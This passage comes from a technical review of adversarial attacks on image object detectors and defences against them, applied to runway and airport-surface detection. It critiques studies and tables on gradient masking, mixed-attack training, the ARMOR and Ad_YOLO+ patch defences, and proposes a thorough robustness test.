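Tang and Li attacked only the location loss in their main airport-surface test. If their scores followed the same ratios, their best five-step score of 77.3 would fall to about 36 to 48 under a class attack. Nobody has run that test, and their perturbation budget was probably smaller, so the real score could be quite different. A YOLO detector should also be tested with an attack on objectness, which was the most effective of the three attacks on driving scenes.

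### Gradients that give an attack no direction

PGD depends on the gradient, so a defence can stop it by making the gradient useless without making the detector any harder to fool. Researchers call this gradient masking. Many detectors turn a raw output z into a score s, and the slope of that function is

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{ds}{dz} = s(1-s)$$

When the raw output z is 2, the score is 0.88 and the slope is 0.105. At z = 20, the score differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, so the slope becomes zero and PGD moves no pixels. A defence that only inflated the raw outputs would therefore look perfectly robust. An attacker can avoid this zero slope by attacking z directly, as the defence-aware attacks in *ARMOR* do.

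Randomness can mask gradients too. If the Lancaster runway network keeps using random normalisation, each pass produces a different gradient, and an attack computed from one pass may fail on the next. The attacker then has to average the gradient over many passes.

Running an attack with a very large budget is a simple way to check that it works. With a budget of 128 grey levels, an attack can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which no detector could interpret. If a detector still scores well at that budget, the attack has failed to search properly.

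### When the test resembles the training

A detector can learn to resist the attack used in training but remain weak against others. Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on images from the PhantomSponges attack. The detector scored 73.0 under that attack but 27.3 under OSFD, which distorts the features that detectors rely on.

Transfer attacks can also make a detector look more robust than it is, even when the two networks are nearly identical. Winter and colleagues tried TOG, an older white-box attack, on two implementations of YOLOv3. It cut mAP from 78.7 to 1.9 on the implementation it was designed for, but only from 75.8 to 59.5 on the other.

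The same effect may partly explain why newer detectors appear robust. DINO, a detector built on transformers, lost 27% of its score to OSFD images made with YOLOv3 and 15% to those made with Faster R-CNN. It lost 40% when the images were made with Mask R-CNN using a transformer base network, which resembles DINO's own. A direct attack on DINO might lower its score even more.

The two aviation studies leave most of these weaknesses open:

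| Possible weakness | Lancaster runway study | Tang and Li's airport-surface study |
|---|---|---|
| Too few steps | Number of steps not reported | Five steps, with a ten-step test of one detector that lowered its score further |
| Same attack in training and test | Yes, the same algorithms made both sets | Mostly: one step on the location loss in training, several in the test |
| Only one loss attacked | Unclear which outputs the attacks targeted | Location loss only in the main test |
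| Uninformative gradients | Possible, because of the random normalisation | Less likely, because the defence adds no random parts |

Neither study appears to have restarted its attacks from several random points, compared a range of attack budgets, designed an attack specifically to defeat its own defence, or tested adversarial patches.

### Training on a mix of attacks

Winter and colleagues, at the French research institute CEA List, asked which attacks are best to train on. They fine-tuned COCO-trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN detectors on attacked images from PASCAL VOC. In the mixed training sets, each photograph appeared once, altered by one of the attacks.

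They then tested every detector against OSFD, EBAD, CAA and PhantomSponges, running most of these attacks at several strengths. An attacker would pick whichever attack works best, so the table gives each detector's lowest score under any of them. EBAD-50 is EBAD with a budget of 50 grey levels, and CAA-30 is the strong version of CAA.

| Fine-tuning images | YOLOv3, clean | YOLOv3, lowest under attack | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, lowest under attack |
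|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.8 | 8.3 | 80.4 | 3.6 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 27.3 | 78.1 | 7.9 |
| CAA-30 | 72.2 | 53.0 | 76.9 | 38.0 |
| EBAD-50 | 68.7 | 49.4 | 74.9 | 33.3 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 74.5 | 51.5 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% CAA-30 | 73.1 | 58.4 | 74.5 | 54.2 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD-50 | 73.0 | 64.8 | 74.3 | 62.1 |

Training on the mix of OSFD and EBAD-50 beat training on any one attack by more than 10 points on both detectors. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' different effects, since OSFD disturbs both the boxes and the classes, while EBAD mainly changes the classes. Compared with fine-tuning on clean images, training on the mix lowered the clean score by 2.8 points for YOLOv3 and 6.1 for Faster R-CNN.

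Part of the gain arises because the mix includes the two attacks that had been most damaging, so attacks outside the mix are a stricter test. Under CAA-30, YOLOv3 scored 69.6 after mixed training, 65.1 after training on OSFD alone, and 66.3 after training on CAA-30 itself. Under PhantomSponges, mixed training improved the score by only 2.0 points over training on OSFD alone.

Robustness carried over better from strong attacks to weak ones than from weak to strong. YOLOv3 trained on OSFD scored 73.6 against a mild form of EBAD with a budget of 10. The detector trained on that form of EBAD scored only 36.9 against OSFD.

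The pixel budget is a poor guide to which attack is stronger. OSFD changes each pixel by at most 7 levels, a lower limit than the mild EBAD's. But OSFD scored about 0.2 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, while the mild EBAD scored 0.11. A robustness claim that includes only the pixel budget therefore omits much of what determines the damage.

#### Old attacks on new weights

Winter and colleagues used the same set of attacks before and after training, and do not report remaking the attack images against the trained detectors. The scores suggest they reused the old attack images. YOLOv3 trained on OSFD scored 73.9 on images altered by the milder CAA and 73.5 on clean ones, and a new attack on the trained weights would be unlikely to improve its accuracy.

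Fine-tuning on clean photographs alone also raised YOLOv3's score under the mild EBAD, from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the closer match between the new training photographs and the test set. Another possible reason is that the attack targeted the detector's old weights, which fine-tuning had changed. The results are therefore best read as robustness to attacks made on an earlier version of the detector. An attacker with the new weights could probably lower the score much further.

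The benchmark covers only digital attacks on the whole image, so it leaves out patches. It also lacks attacks designed purely to make objects vanish, the most worrying kind for an intruder detector, because the researchers found no recent one with published code. The mix of attacks that performed best may not suit runway detection either, since a detector with a single class cannot confuse a runway with another class. An aviation version might combine attacks that hide runways with attacks that create false ones.

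### Why resisting faint changes need not stop a patch

Adversarial training with a small budget exposes the detector to faint changes across the whole image, whereas a patch changes a few pixels completely. Suppose a first-layer filter adds up nine neighbouring pixels, each multiplied by a weight of about 0.1. An attack with a budget of 8 levels per pixel can shift the total by at most 7.2. A patch that changes each pixel by 120 levels can shift it by 108, 15 times as much, and the training has not prepared the later layers for a shift that large.

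Li, Zhu and colleagues point out that adversarial training often works poorly against kinds of attack not used in training. However, they found that training on faint whole-image changes gives some protection against patches.

Detectors trained only on small patches also did badly against adversarial textures, which are patterns that cover most of an object's surface, such as printed clothing. The closest aviation equivalent would be a paint scheme. Doubling the patch size during training made the detectors less robust, perhaps because a large patch destroys most of the information about the object.

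Training on small patches combined with faint changes to the whole image worked better. A Faster R-CNN trained this way scored 60.2 and 56.4 average precision when people wore two kinds of adversarial texture that it had not trained on. The first score was 29.7 points above the best earlier defence. Li, Zhu and colleagues also vary the position of each training patch, because a detector could otherwise use a patch at a fixed place to locate the box.

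### Random patches in place of an attack

*ARMOR* deals with a problem that a small airport might share: a fixed camera with fewer than 1,000 labelled images. Its developers tried fine-tuning with ordinary adversarial training first, but it was unstable and gave bad results in every setting. They report no scores for it. Their own method uses no optimised attacks in training:

1. Fine-tune a YOLOv3 car detector on the images from the site, with added copies that simulate snow, fog and other weather.
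2. Black out everything outside the labelled boxes, put a patch of random pixels in the middle of each car, and continue training.
3. Return the original images to the training set and train again, so that the detector does not report every region that isn't black as a car.

The masking forces the detector to rely on the car itself, and the random patches train it to detect cars that are partly hidden. The developers tested the trained detector with two optimised patches, both smooth enough to print. They made the transfer patch using the original, undefended detector and the defence-aware patch using the trained detector's weights.

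The results below show what each part of the training added. Confidence is the detector's average score for real cars, and AP is average precision, from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean confidence / AP | Transfer patch, confidence / AP | Defence-aware patch, confidence / AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with simulated weather | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.99 | 0.14 / 0.95 |
| With random patches | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.52 / 0.92 | 0.25 / 0.92 |
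| With random patches and blacked-out backgrounds | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.76 / 0.47 | 0.59 / 0.30 |
| All three stages (ARMOR) | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.97 |

#### What confidence and average precision each miss

The first row shows that average precision (AP) can be high even when a detector fails. Under the defence-aware patch, the fine-tuned detector had an AP of 0.95, but its average confidence was 0.14, so it would have missed almost every car at the usual threshold of 0.50. AP stayed high because the cars still scored higher than nearly everything else in the pictures.

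Confidence is measured only on real cars, so false alarms do not affect it. After training with blacked-out backgrounds, the detector gave cars an average confidence of 0.81 on clean images, but its AP was only 0.64 because it also reported many cars that were not there.

Under the defence-aware patch, ARMOR's scores average 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the cars fall below the 0.50 threshold, so the detector would miss them even though the average is above it. The share of cars found at the threshold would have been a more useful figure.

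#### How far the gains hold

The developers report a gain of up to 0.32, from 0.30 for the best competing defence to 0.62 for ARMOR. The competing defences had an easier test in one respect, because three of them add a processing step to the fine-tuned detector but faced a patch made against the detector without that step. A patch designed around each defence might have lowered their scores further.

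ARMOR's own score also fell under a stronger attack. The average confidence ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, depending on how the developers built the defence-aware patch. The strongest patch, which started from random pixels instead of the transfer patch, lowered the average to 0.48, below the usual threshold.

The method worked on two other set-ups. On 541 drone images of a car park, ARMOR's confidence fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.71 under the defence-aware patch, while the fine-tuned detector's fell from 0.94 to 0.43. A much smaller network, YOLOv11n, had an average confidence of 0.68 both on clean images and under a patch made for YOLOv3.

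In the physical trials, the developers printed the transfer patch and fixed it to the roofs of real cars. The fine-tuned detector's confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.38 and ARMOR's from 0.92 to 0.75. The developers did not print the more damaging defence-aware patch.

A second trial used moving palm-sized toy cars to create blur. On blurred cars without a patch, ARMOR averaged 0.65 and the fine-tuned detector 0.95, a loss that does not appear in the main results. With the patch, ARMOR was ahead, at 0.59 compared with 0.23. The training images had no motion blur, and the developers suspect that a detector forced to rely on the car's own appearance is affected more when that appearance changes. A camera on a vibrating aircraft could cause a similar loss, so the clean tests should include blur.

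ARMOR's developers attribute its success to learning a more compact set of relevant features, but their measurements only weakly support this. They estimate that its features vary along 1.64 dimensions on average, compared with 1.74 for the undefended detector, and both estimates have a standard deviation of more than 0.5.

### Teaching a detector to find the patch

A detector can also learn to detect the patch itself. Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*, built Ad_YOLO+ by adding "patch" to YOLOv5x's classes. They pasted patches onto objects in drone images, covering 30% of each object's box, and combined these images with COCO. Each training batch was 80% clean and 20% patched. The detector marks both the object and the patch, so it could warn an operator that someone is tampering with the scene.

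Ad_YOLO+ scored 85.4% on clean COCO images. The study calls this top-1 accuracy, a classification metric, but elsewhere defines clean performance as average precision at 50% overlap, so the score is hard to compare with those of other detectors. In simulated tracking, Ad_YOLO+ had similar clean accuracy to an ordinary YOLOv5s, a much smaller network, so it may have lost accuracy in training.

When attacked in a flight and driving simulator, Ad_YOLO+ scored 71.4 in average precision for the tracked object, while YOLOv5s scored 8.8. Its robust accuracy on the patched drone images was 74.63%. Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani call this figure "provable" and define the term as a mathematical guarantee, but tests with particular patches cannot guarantee accuracy against other patches.

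They also call their attacks adaptive because the patch moves and changes size with the object. This is a weaker test than an attack designed around the defence. They made the patches using ordinary YOLOv5 networks, whereas an attacker who knew about Ad_YOLO+ would look for a pattern that lowers the scores of both the object and the patch. Even without such an attack, Ad_YOLO+ did worse on patches built from other image collections and sometimes failed to detect them.

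Patches are probably a greater danger on the ground than in flight. A patch covering 30% of a distant intruder's 14-by-5-pixel box has about 21 pixels, too few to show a detailed pattern. An attacker has much more room on a runway or a nearby vehicle.

### The test an aviation claim would have to pass

A convincing test would attack the trained detector itself, using its final weights and every added module, and would have five parts:

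1. **All losses.** Attack the class, location and objectness losses separately, then their total. For each image, keep the most damaging result. For a runway system, also attack the final position estimate, since a small shift of the box could cause a large error there.
2. **More steps and restarts.** Use steps of no more than a quarter of the budget and start from several random points. Keep increasing the number of steps and restarts until the score stops falling.
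3. **Several budgets.** Report scores at budgets such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, and confirm that accuracy falls to zero at 128. A single budget cannot show whether robustness fades gradually or ends abruptly just beyond the training budget.
4. **Unseen attacks.** Include attacks that hide objects, attacks that fabricate them, and images made with other networks. For runways and airport surfaces, add printed patches, including one designed around the defence.
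5. **Results by target size.** Give the share of targets found at each size or distance, on clean and attacked images, with the confidence threshold and false-alarm rate used in service.

The digital part of this test is practical to run. Four losses, four budgets, five restarts and 50 steps require 4,000 pairs of forward and backward passes per image. A set of 2,221 images, the size of the Lancaster study's synthetic test set, would need about 8.9 million pairs. A graphics card that handles 100 pairs per second would finish in about 25 hours, compared with the five and a half days estimated for one PGD-10 training run.
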